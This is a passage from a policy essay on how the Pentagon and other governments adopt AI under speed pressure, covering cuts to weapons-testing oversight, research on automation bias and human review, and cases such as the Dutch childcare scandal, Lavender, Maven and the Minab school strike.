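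Research on how public bodies treat risk has not usually drawn these distinctions. In *Risk Culture in Public and Private Organizations* (1998), Barry Bozeman and Gordon Kingsley asked managers whether their colleagues and superiors took risks and encouraged others to do so. Public managers did not report a more cautious culture than private ones, despite the stereotype. Managers reported more risk-taking where the organization had a clear mission and senior people trusted their staff. They reported less where red tape was heavy, where promotion had little to do with performance, and where elected officials were closely involved.

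Attention from elected officials is a form of oversight, so it may discourage harmless experiments along with dangerous ones. The finding about red tape is more encouraging. Bozeman has defined red tape as rules that burden people without serving a legitimate purpose. A test that finds faults isn't red tape by that definition, however long it takes. An agency could therefore become bolder by dropping useless rules and keeping its tests, but it would have to know which rules are useless. The survey can't establish causation, and a manager who called colleagues risk-takers could have had any of the three attitudes in mind.

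### Challenger

An organization can also gradually come to accept a danger without anyone deciding to take more risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan gives the best-known account of this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past the two rubber O-rings that should have sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets.

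The engineers who designed the joint had not expected hot gas to damage the rings, but it eroded one on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They studied the damage, calculated that the ring could survive much worse, and classed the problem as an acceptable risk. When they found more damage after later flights, they did the same, and each decision became a precedent for the next. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. The people involved mostly followed NASA's rules, reported the damage to their superiors, and completed the reviews and paperwork.

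On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. They could not prove that cold had caused the heat damage found on the boosters' O-rings after earlier flights, and their managers overruled them after NASA officials objected. The presidential commission that investigated the accident later compared all the earlier flights. O-rings had suffered heat damage on 3 of the 20 flights with joint temperatures of 66 degrees or more, and on all 4 of the colder ones. NASA and Thiokol had these figures before the launch, but they mostly discussed the flights with damage, which showed no clear pattern on their own.

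A run of safe flights was also weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. The shuttle had 24 safe launches before Challenger. If each launch had a 4 percent chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe launches in a row would still be about 38 percent.

If an office's AI tool has made 20 mistakes that did no harm, staff may come to treat that sort of mistake as harmless, although they have only been lucky so far. An office that replaces its model every month has even less evidence that such mistakes are harmless, because its good record comes from a model it no longer uses.

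Vaughan's account is a reason to rely less on the good intentions of the people who run a program, and to have outsiders who did not make the earlier decisions review the whole record. NASA had a safety staff for this purpose, but the commission found that cuts had seriously limited what the staff could do.

### Acquisition risk and operational risk

The Pentagon justifies speed as a trade between two kinds of risk. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," Hegseth said in November 2025, Military Times reports. Acquisition risk is the chance that a program wastes money or delivers something that doesn't work. Operational risk is the chance that troops fail or die because of the equipment they have or lack. A six-month review leaves troops without the equipment for six months and may protect only the budget.

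The argument holds for a prototype that fails on a test range, where the loss is money, but not for a fault that nobody finds before fielding, which becomes an operational risk. Speed saves lives only if earlier fielding prevents more deaths than undetected faults cause, as a simple model can show.

Suppose that a working system would save *s* lives a month and that testing takes *T* months. There is a probability *p* that the system has a serious fault, which testing would catch. If the military fields the system untested, a faulty one costs *c* lives a month until its users discover the fault after *d* months. Fielding at once then saves more lives than testing first if:

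*(1 − p) × s × T > p × c × d*

The decision to field a system before testing it depends on what troops lose by waiting for a good system and what they lose by getting a bad one. For example, a system might save 4 lives a month if it works, but have a 25 percent chance of a serious fault that would kill 10 people a month. Delaying it for a six-month test would lose 18 lives on average. Fielding it untested would lose an average of 1.25 lives if users discovered the fault in two weeks, which clearly favors speed, but 30 if they took a year. The two losses are equal if discovery takes a little over seven months.

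The military could also run a partial test. If it took two weeks and caught half of the serious faults, the delay would lead to 1.5 deaths. If the missed faults took a year to discover, they would cause another 15, for a total of 16.5, which is fewer than with either the full test or no test. These numbers are invented, and in practice *p* is the hardest to know, because an organization learns it by testing.

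Delay has been dangerous in some cases. In February 2005, Marines in Iraq urgently requested 1,169 mine-resistant vehicles because roadside bombs were killing troops in Humvees. The request stalled, and the vehicles arrived in large numbers only after Defense Secretary Robert Gates made them a top priority in May 2007. The Pentagon still tested the vehicles while buying them, and it dropped designs that did badly. The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan later argued that the vehicles saved few more lives than cheaper ones with medium armor, but both kinds were much safer than what many troops were driving in the meantime.

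Long testing doesn't guarantee a good product either. Steckler describes the Fire Scout, an unmanned Navy helicopter that first flew a year after its 2012 contract but was not cleared for operations until 2019. A series of accidents grounded the fleet the next year, and in 2024 the Navy decided to get rid of it.

Rushing a program can also delay it. The Pentagon took more acquisition risk with the THAAD missile defense system, which began testing in 1995 and failed repeatedly. Its maker, Lockheed, blamed the failures on rushed development and poor quality control. The Army did not field the system until 2008.

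In peacetime, fielding a system sooner saves almost no lives, because nobody needs it in combat yet. Supporters of fast adoption reply that wars start without warning and that an army can't train with equipment it doesn't have. Steckler agrees that by the time a major war begins, it may be too late to change how a military fights. This is a better reason to let troops practice early with prototypes than to shorten tests, since a country at peace has time to test.

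The trade between acquisition risk, which taxpayers bear, and operational risk, which troops bear, also leaves out the risk to a family living near a wrongly identified target.

### The January strategy

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth signed the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. The strategy is a six-page memo built around seven "pace-setting projects". One develops AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Another, GenAI.mil, gives about three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models.

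The memo contains some support for all three attitudes to risk. Hegseth wanted small teams to compete, give AI to users and gather their feedback "within days not years". This willingness to experiment could improve oversight. But he also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well an AI system does what people intend. He offered no estimate of either risk, and his claim covers both travel forms and targeting, though errors in the two have very different consequences.

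Hegseth told the AI office to arrange deliveries with vendors so that the department can deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. He also made this a primary criterion for buying models, which gives vendors a commercial reason to meet the schedule. Kane and Chaudhry object that rushing an evaluation is self-defeating, because if nobody has worked out where a model fails, its operators will learn not to trust it and will stop using it.

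The strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, next to contracting and hiring rules. It creates the Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which Hegseth said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks". On this view a slow test is a danger to troops, which is sometimes true. But the board would need to consider in each case what the test might find, and the strategy doesn't require it to. The strategy also doesn't put a time limit on waivers or require the board to publish them.

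The board can't waive a statute, so the law still requires testing of the largest weapons programs. Testing rules for smaller and faster programs are easier to waive because more of them are the department's own policies. The under secretary for research and engineering is in charge of the board and has also supervised the AI office since August 2025. The same official is therefore responsible for the pace of AI adoption and for deciding which checks can be waived to speed it up.

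The department's choice of measures will also affect what it notices. The memo requires monthly reports on how quickly the main projects deploy AI, and calls for measures of how much people use each system and how it affects their missions. Managers are to base funding decisions mainly on usage and mission impact. A good measure of mission impact would count failures, but the memo doesn't include an error rate, and a popular tool that is often wrong would score well on speed and usage.

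### The June memorandum and what followed

President Trump's June 5 memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is more balanced than some descriptions of it. It calls for making the most advanced models available "without delay" and gives agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures for that purpose. Kane and Chaudhry write that it mandates the deployment of new models in a month, but it contains no such deadline.

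The memorandum also assigns some of the assurance work. The defense secretary, acting through the head of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. A wider group had the same time to write a joint strategy on AI risk management. The memorandum calls for an AI test range, if Congress funds it, but doesn't specify who will run the tests or how many staff they will have.

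In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) interprets the memorandum and an executive order from the same month as a sign of a more cautious approach. Kane and Chaudhry think the memorandum reinforces a habit of adopting AI first and building the necessary systems later. The memorandum's text supports both readings, because it requires faster adoption and "rigorous oversight" without specifying which takes priority when they conflict.

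The deadlines have passed. The Pentagon had until September 3 to update its directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not appear to have announced a new version. The testing methods were due by October 3. White House officials were to review them before any publication, so they may exist even though no version is public.

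Other news since August mostly concerns speed. In October Hegseth issued a directive to speed up work on counter-drone weapons. A spokesperson told Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, that the task force in charge would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". Hegseth sent out a corrected copy of the guidance in November. The argument from operational risk is strongest here because drones already threaten American troops.

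The department is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unify its drone operations. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on December 2 that, two months after Hegseth proposed the command, a memo had set deadlines for establishing it.

The GenAI.mil platform shows that agencies don't always move quickly when ordered to. In December 2025, officials said that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok would soon join Google's Gemini on it. They arrived almost nine months later, on August 31, 2026, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, though an official told Vincent that the department was "moving at wartime speed". Part of the delay was due to what Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, calls "months of security testing".

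So some checks remained in place despite the pressure. Both products received Impact Level 5 clearance, which covers whether an environment is safe for sensitive unclassified data, not how often the model gets something like a shipping schedule wrong. The department may have maintained security checks better than others because a leak would harm the department itself.

### The weapons testing office after the cuts

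In a May 27, 2025, memo, Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to eliminate every function that the law did not require or that duplicated other work. He said an internal review had found such functions and that the change would save $300 million a year.

GAO published a review of the results in June 2026. Before the memo, the office had 126 authorized civilian positions, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. Hegseth ordered a cut to 30, and the number had risen back to 45 by September 2025. The ordered cut was 76 percent of authorized positions, or 72 percent of filled ones. After the partial recovery, the cut was 64 percent of authorized positions. These different measures may explain why published figures for the cut vary so much.

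The number of programs the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. Some programs had finished testing, merged with others or been canceled. For others, the office decided that oversight was no longer necessary. Those decisions are harder to judge from outside, because an office that has just lost most of its staff has a motive to reach that conclusion.

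Even with the shorter list, each person had more work. The office had about 2.1 programs for every authorized civilian position before the cuts and 3.8 afterward. These averages include administrative staff and leave out military personnel, but the people who assess individual programs also told GAO that they had more programs than before, some in fields they did not know well. The office lacked expertise in electronic warfare in particular. It also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped.

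Coverage is lowest on the faster routes. In February 2026 the office's list included 15 of roughly 110 active programs in the middle tier. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in 2024 to expand this coverage. Staff feared that the armed services could use the middle tier to avoid tests that the law requires of larger programs. GAO reports this fear but doesn't say that any service has done so.

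The reorganization strengthened some areas, including cyber and space, where new units gained staff faster than most of the office. But it also abolished two directorates, one of which had handled policy and emerging technologies. The office's deputy directors lost their senior civilian rank, equivalent to a two-star general's, which matters when a tester has to tell a service that its new weapon doesn't work.

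GAO concluded that weapons are now more likely to reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", though it found no confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching them. DOT&E maintains in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that it continued to ensure adequate testing. Both claims can be true for now, since faults take time to appear and fewer people are looking for them. As of May, DOT&E had not delivered a report that Congress wanted within 60 days on how the cuts had affected testing, and in June it was still analyzing its workload.

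Outsiders have since lost much of their access to the results. In August 2026 the office removed 25 years of unclassified annual reports from its public website. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports* recounts that the office's new director, Amy Henninger, moved them to a network for people with military access cards because adversaries could use AI to search them for weaknesses. POGO, a watchdog group, found that the reports could still be reached on the same site on August 17, though the links to them were gone, and has published copies. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to explain the removal, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

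The security worry is reasonable, because AI makes it easier to combine hundreds of small facts into a picture of a weapon's flaws. The department could have addressed it by withholding technical details or delaying publication. After the removal, Congress can still get the reports, but journalists cannot, and neither can soldiers' families, who have the strongest interest in whether the equipment works.

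### Drones in Ukraine and rifles in Vietnam

Ukraine comes closest to a case where fielding first and learning afterward has worked. The two-week approvals that Steckler describes suit its drones partly because it uses so many of them. Ukraine deploys about 9,000 drones a day, many of which cost less than $1,000. If units fly one design 1,000 times a day, a fault that occurs once in 1,000 flights will appear about once a day. On an aircraft that flies once a week, the same fault would take an average of 19 years to appear.

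The users also have a strong incentive to report what they see. When Russian jamming cut the radio link between pilots and drones, units began controlling some drones through fiber-optic cable. Companies now sell AI guidance modules for about $300 that help a drone keep going after it loses its signal. Steckler cites a 2025 estimate that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The American-made Switchblade, which costs roughly $100,000, performed badly at first because its testing had not prepared it for such intense jamming.

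In the earlier model, *s* is large for Ukraine because its troops need drones today, and *d* is small because failures show up within days. A drone failure also has minor consequences. Most drones still have a human pilot, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025. Ukraine has been slower to hand decisions to fully autonomous systems, whose mistakes would be more serious.

Ukraine's drone makers learn much more from this feedback about failures that hurt the country's own soldiers than about failures that hurt anyone else. A pilot notices when a drone crashes or loses its signal, and wants it fixed. But if a guidance module steers toward a civilian car that resembles a military one, the pilot may never find out, and the people in the car can't report the error. Steckler notes that the precision of AI-assisted strikes remains low.

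The M-16 rifle shows that fast reports from users aren't enough either. The US Army rushed the rifle to Vietnam in the mid-1960s, where it soon began to jam in combat. In the spring of 1967, Marines fighting in the hills near Khe Sanh found comrades dead beside rifles they had been trying to clear.

The rifle's original design had done well in field trials in Vietnam in 1962. In 1964 the Army approved a different gunpowder for the ammunition, which made the rifle fire faster and left more residue. The Army also omitted a chrome lining in the chamber, which would have resisted corrosion, and many soldiers received no cleaning kit or proper instructions. Accounts differ on how much each decision contributed to the jams. James Fallows, in a 1981 article for *The Atlantic*, put most of the blame on the powder and reported that tests in 1965 had already shown it caused more jams. According to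 Fallows, the Army then let the manufacturer use the older powder in acceptance tests, so rifles passed with ammunition that many soldiers would not get.

Soldiers noticed the fault at once and wrote home about it. At first, officials tended to blame them for not cleaning their rifles. A House subcommittee investigated in 1967 and concluded that the Army's failure to correct the ammunition problem "borders on criminal negligence". Chrome-lined chambers, modified parts and better cleaning equipment then made the rifle reliable, and later versions stayed in service for decades.

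Ukrainian soldiers and American Marines could both see that their equipment was failing. A Ukrainian unit can replace a bad drone with another kind, so drone makers lose customers if they ignore complaints. A Marine had to carry the rifle he was issued, and the officials who could change it were far from the fighting and had approved the decisions that caused the trouble. In the model, *d* therefore has to include both the time it takes to notice a fault and the time it takes for someone with authority to act on it.

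The M-16 also shows the risk of changing a system after it has been tested. Testers had approved one combination of rifle and ammunition, but soldiers received another. An AI vendor does something similar when it changes a model after its evaluation, and the change may look just as minor.

The Army is now introducing a new rifle, the XM7. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* reports that the independent testing office no longer oversees the rifle's operational tests. It still oversees live-fire tests, which mainly concern what the weapon does to a target. The jamming in Vietnam was an operational problem. The Army will still run its own trials and may run them well, but soldiers will depend on those trials, as they did in 1967.

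### Risk-taking that leaves room for oversight

In practice, a willingness to run experiments that may fail depends on oversight. An agency learns from a trial only if somebody decides beforehand what would count as failure, records the results and reports the bad ones. An agency that punishes failed trials will get fewer trials and less honest reports. More tolerance for risk would help overseers in this respect, and Bozeman and Kingsley's findings suggest that such tolerance goes along with trust from senior managers and a clear mission.

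An agency can also call a deployment an experiment when it isn't one. The January strategy describes GenAI.mil as a way to spread AI experimentation, but the platform is open to three million people, and the strategy specifies no result that would lead the department to withdraw a model. That approach may be acceptable for drafting travel forms. If the department introduced a targeting tool the same way, it would be fielding a system with unknown failures, even if it called the deployment a trial.

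Fielding such a system is sometimes right, as it was for many of Ukraine's drones. It is compatible with oversight when users can recognize a failure quickly, when they or someone they can reach has the power to stop using the system, and when few people are exposed at first. Few AI systems that make or shape decisions about people meet the first condition. A drone's pilot can tell when it crashes, but a strike on the wrong target, for example, may look like a success. Independent testing has to reveal the failures that users can't recognize quickly.

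An organization that is willing to let others bear the harm from its systems cannot oversee them properly, even if it tests them and keeps good records. Robodebt's officials received accurate warnings for years and faced few consequences for ignoring them, while claimants paid the debts. Such an organization can know about a fault and still have no reason to correct it, unless a court, a legislature or the people affected can make it bear some of the harm.

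## Whether people can check AI output at the speed it is produced

When testing misses a fault in an AI system, a government body usually relies on its staff to notice the wrong outputs case by case, which gets harder as the system produces more. But a reviewer with plenty of time can still fail for lack of information, skill or the freedom to disagree, so slowing the AI down doesn't necessarily improve review.

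### What reviewers need

Gaube and colleagues describe three things a human overseer might achieve, each more demanding than the last. The first is to take over when the system fails, and the second is to detect and override individual errors. The third is for the person and the system together to do better than either would alone, which requires the person to correct the system when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right. Rules that make someone approve every decision assume that people can at least detect errors.

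More time per case, which the hypothetical benefits agency lacked, helps only up to a point, because people often miss things that rarely appear. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in a 2005 experiment in which people searched for tools in pictures resembling airport baggage scans. Participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did, and 30 percent when only one in 100 did. Checking an accurate AI is similar to that last search, because the AI's errors are rare.

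A more accurate AI would still leave fewer errors overall. At Wolfe's rates, people checking 1,000 pictures would miss 35 of 500 tools if half the pictures contained one, and 3 of 10 if one in 100 did. But an agency that tests its reviewers on a batch full of mistakes will overestimate the share they catch in ordinary work.

Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the system. If an AI summarizes a claimant's file and the reviewer reads only the summary, the reviewer can judge whether the recommendation follows from the summary but not whether the summary is accurate.

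In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people review an AI's labels for images. Some had to correct any label they flagged as wrong, while others only had to flag it. The extra work of correcting labels made people less engaged and more likely to accept wrong ones. Paying people for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were skeptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it, so an agency that picks its most enthusiastic staff to run a new system may miss more errors.

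### Experiments on automation bias

Researchers can measure automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, in an experiment because they know which advice is wrong. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants chose which of several teachers should lose a contract. Participants saw predictions of the teachers' performance, from either an algorithm or human experts, and other evidence that conflicted with the predictions. Automation bias would have led them to follow the algorithm more often than the experts. They did not do so in any of the experiments, the first two of which had 605 and 904 participants and the third 1,345 civil servants.

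The second experiment found a different bias. Participants were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal over childcare benefits had made officials more alert to discrimination.

These results are only partly reassuring, because the experiments compared two sources of advice and don't show that officials checked either one well. If an agency replaces an expert with an algorithm that makes 50 times as many recommendations, its staff may defer at the same rate and let through 50 times as many mistakes.

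Horowitz, who developed adoption-capacity theory, and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants judged whether an aircraft in an image was friendly or hostile, received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little deferred to it too much, and the bias leveled off among those who knew the most. A short training course might therefore make staff more trusting without helping them spot errors, though the experiment compared people who already differed in knowledge rather than training anyone. The participants were also members of the public, and a trained air defense crew might behave differently.

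A newer study with a language model gives some support to that worry about training. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of instruction in using AI. Each worked through six diagnostic cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half of the physicians received sound advice, and the other half received advice in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. All of them could ignore the advice and consult other sources. The physicians who received sound advice averaged 84.9 percent, and those who received flawed advice averaged 73.3 percent. Part of this gap exists because good advice helped the first group, so the gap overstates how much worse flawed advice was than no advice.

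*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, reports three experiments in which 1,372 participants answered reasoning questions whose obvious answer is wrong. Some participants worked without AI, while others could consult an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly instructed to be right on some questions and wrong on others. In the first experiment, access to the assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 points when it was wrong. Participants' overall scores changed when they were under time pressure, or when they were paid for correct answers and told how they did, but a faulty assistant still lowered their scores.

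With those figures, an assistant that is right with probability *q* raises average accuracy if:

*25q > 15(1 − q)*

That is true whenever *q* is above 37.5 percent. So an agency could introduce a mediocre assistant, find that its staff make fewer mistakes on average, and conclude that human review works, even though the staff do worse than before on the cases where the assistant is wrong.

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, a person and an AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. Together they tended to do better than either alone when the person was better at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Human review is therefore most likely to improve results when reviewers are better at the task than the system and have time to do it.

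### Ben Green's argument

Ben Green, a legal scholar and data scientist, takes such findings as a reason to stop relying on human review as the main safeguard. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies from around the world. Some prohibit fully automated decisions, some require officials to keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that almost none of this helps because people cannot reliably do what the policies require. They defer to bad advice, override good advice and often introduce their own biases.

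Green also argues that requiring human review can do harm as well as fail to prevent it. Suppose critics object that an algorithm for predicting which parents will neglect their children is often wrong. The agency can reply that a caseworker makes the final decision. This answers the objection only if caseworkers catch the errors, but it may be enough to get the algorithm approved. If a child then comes to harm, the agency can blame the caseworker who accepted the score, even though the caseworker had little control over the system.

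Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it before adoption. This would slow a fast adopter considerably, because the agency would need to test its human overseers as well as its software.

The best evidence against the pessimistic part of the argument comes from a child welfare office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there use a risk score to help decide whether to investigate calls about possible abuse or neglect. For a time, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) reviewed the staff's decisions and found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

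The staff in Allegheny County could form their own opinion from the call and the family's records, and they handled one call at a time. The study shows that experienced officials can correct a machine under these conditions, so it counts against assuming that they can't. It is also compatible with Green's demand that agencies supply evidence.

Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), accepts that overseers may be incompetent or biased and proposes designing oversight to allow for this. The proposed principles include making overseers justify their decisions, having them decide in groups, limiting their terms and letting courts review what they do. Democracies already apply this kind of distrust to officials. But panels and written justifications take time, so they are better suited to deciding whether to keep using a system than to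 checking thousands of individual outputs a day.

Gaube and colleagues share Green's worry that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, because it makes people responsible for harm they cannot prevent. They conclude that organizations need to assign, train and equip their overseers properly. They disagree with Green partly over who must prove whether oversight works. If an agency must show that its reviewers catch errors before it can use a system, many systems will be delayed. Critics who must instead show afterward that the reviewers failed will need records that the agency controls.

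### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The scandal that may have influenced Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's civil servants involved reviewers who lacked information. From 2013 the Dutch tax administration used a risk model to score applications for childcare benefits, and staff manually reviewed those with the highest scores. The model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the reviewing officials saw the score but not the reasons for it.

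A high score could come from something relevant, such as an unusual number of childcare hours, or from the applicant's nationality. An official who saw only the score could not tell which. The official could look for mistakes in the file, but already knew that the computer had flagged the applicant as suspicious, and many honest applications are missing a signature or have a miscalculated hour.

Small mistakes had severe consequences because the administration took an all-or-nothing approach. A parent who could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs might have to repay a whole year's benefit, often thousands of euros. Tens of thousands of parents were wrongly accused of fraud or had to repay money on such grounds, and some lost their homes. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. The Dutch data protection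 authority later fined the tax administration €2.75 million for using nationality data in unlawful and discriminatory ways.

Showing officials the reasons for each score would have exposed the use of nationality sooner, but it might not have made them better at judging individual cases. In a 2021 experiment, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Much of the damage also had little to do with the model. Fraud investigators pursued some groups of parents without it, and the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach until 2019, so even a reviewer who understood every score would have had to apply a cruel rule.

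### Twenty seconds per person in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system that the Israeli military is said to have used in Gaza to identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Six anonymous intelligence officers said that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorizing a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

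The officers said the military had checked a sample of several hundred names and found the system right about 90 percent of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 were not militants. The system sometimes marked police officers, civil defense workers or men who shared a name with a militant. Checking that the target was male would catch few of these errors, because nearly everyone the system wrongly marked was male. Even with two minutes per person, an officer would have had to check something else to catch them, such as evidence of what the man had done.

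The Israeli military denies this account. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. Both accounts could be accurate, because the military may have been describing its written rules while the officers described what they did in practice. Without the military's records, outsiders can't establish how long a typical review took or how many names the reviewers rejected.

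### Maven in the Iran campaign

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir makes for the US military, is a more recent case and does more of the strike planning. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It also suggests which unit should strike a target and how. Adding Claude raised its reported capacity from 1,000 targets a day to 5,000.

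Kane and Chaudhry report that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used the combination to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. This was more than twice the tempo of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but this isn't necessarily how long anyone spent reviewing each one, because many people can work in parallel and planners may have prepared some targets years before.

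Former officials interviewed for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) said that the AI largely did what it was programmed to do, but that the people using it may not be able to keep up. One of them, Steven Feldstein, said that the military uses such systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. If leaders judge success by speed and scale, a reviewer who rejects a target makes the operation look less successful.

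Careful review matters more when the system is less accurate. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects and human analysts identified 84 percent. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent.

Suppose Maven labels 1,000 objects and, at its 2024 accuracy rate, gets 600 right. If analysts have time to label every object themselves and are right 84 percent of the time, 840 of the final labels will be correct. If they have time for only a quarter of the objects, chosen at random, and accept Maven's labels for the rest, they will get 210 of their 250 right and Maven will get 450 of its 750, for a total of 660. The military could still say that a human was involved, but the result would be much closer to Maven's accuracy than to the analysts'.

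Those figures are at least two years old, and the software has probably improved since. They also measure how well Maven recognized objects in images, which the language model may not do at all. The public doesn't know how accurate the 2026 version is, how many people review its output or what share of its targets they reject. An error in ranking targets may also be harder to notice than a mislabeled truck. Kane and Chaudhry warn that language models produce fluent recommendations with precise coordinates, which may encourage operators to defer to them, as Patriot crews learned to defer to their system.

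Supporters of military AI say it protects civilians by making strikes more accurate. Shabibi investigated its early use in Somalia for the news site The Intercept and for Airwars, which records civilian casualties. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports no evidence that introducing Maven, an AI system, reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Maven may not have caused the rise in deaths, because the Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017. But if AI had made targeting much safer, the investigation might have found some sign of it.

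### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during classes. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that at least 165 civilians had died, and Steckler puts the figure at more than 175. The local prosecutor's final count is 156, which Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) breaks down as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child.

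The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Walls had separated the two for about a decade, but a US intelligence database still listed the building as military. In 2019 an American analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded it in a digital tool. That tool had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation. People reviewed the building several times after that without updating the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

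The evidence public by August did not point to a discrete AI error. According to Just Security, officials told reporters early on that such an error was unlikely and blamed the outdated entry. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported much the same from its sources in March. It explains that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound was a fixed site that the military had identified long before.

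In September and October, Bloomberg reported more of what the Pentagon's own investigators had concluded. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) relays an account from officials familiar with the inquiry, who described failures that included old intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. Satellite images had shown a playground and sports markings years before the attack. Crust News relays the October account, which also mentions flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on AI.

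The earlier and later accounts can both be true. An AI system can process a wrong database entry exactly as designed, and the people who rely on it can fail to ask where the entry came from. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argued in July, before the later findings came out, that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence but can amplify such failures by changing the conditions in which people make judgments. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* similarly questions whether "human error" can be separated from the systems that shape how people process intelligence.

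Reviewers needed a recent image or the analyst's note to prevent the strike. Extra time spent rereading the same entry would not have been enough. US targeting doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which analysts check the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command carried it out. Because vetting is optional and takes hours, it is an obvious step to drop when commanders want 1,000 targets in a day.

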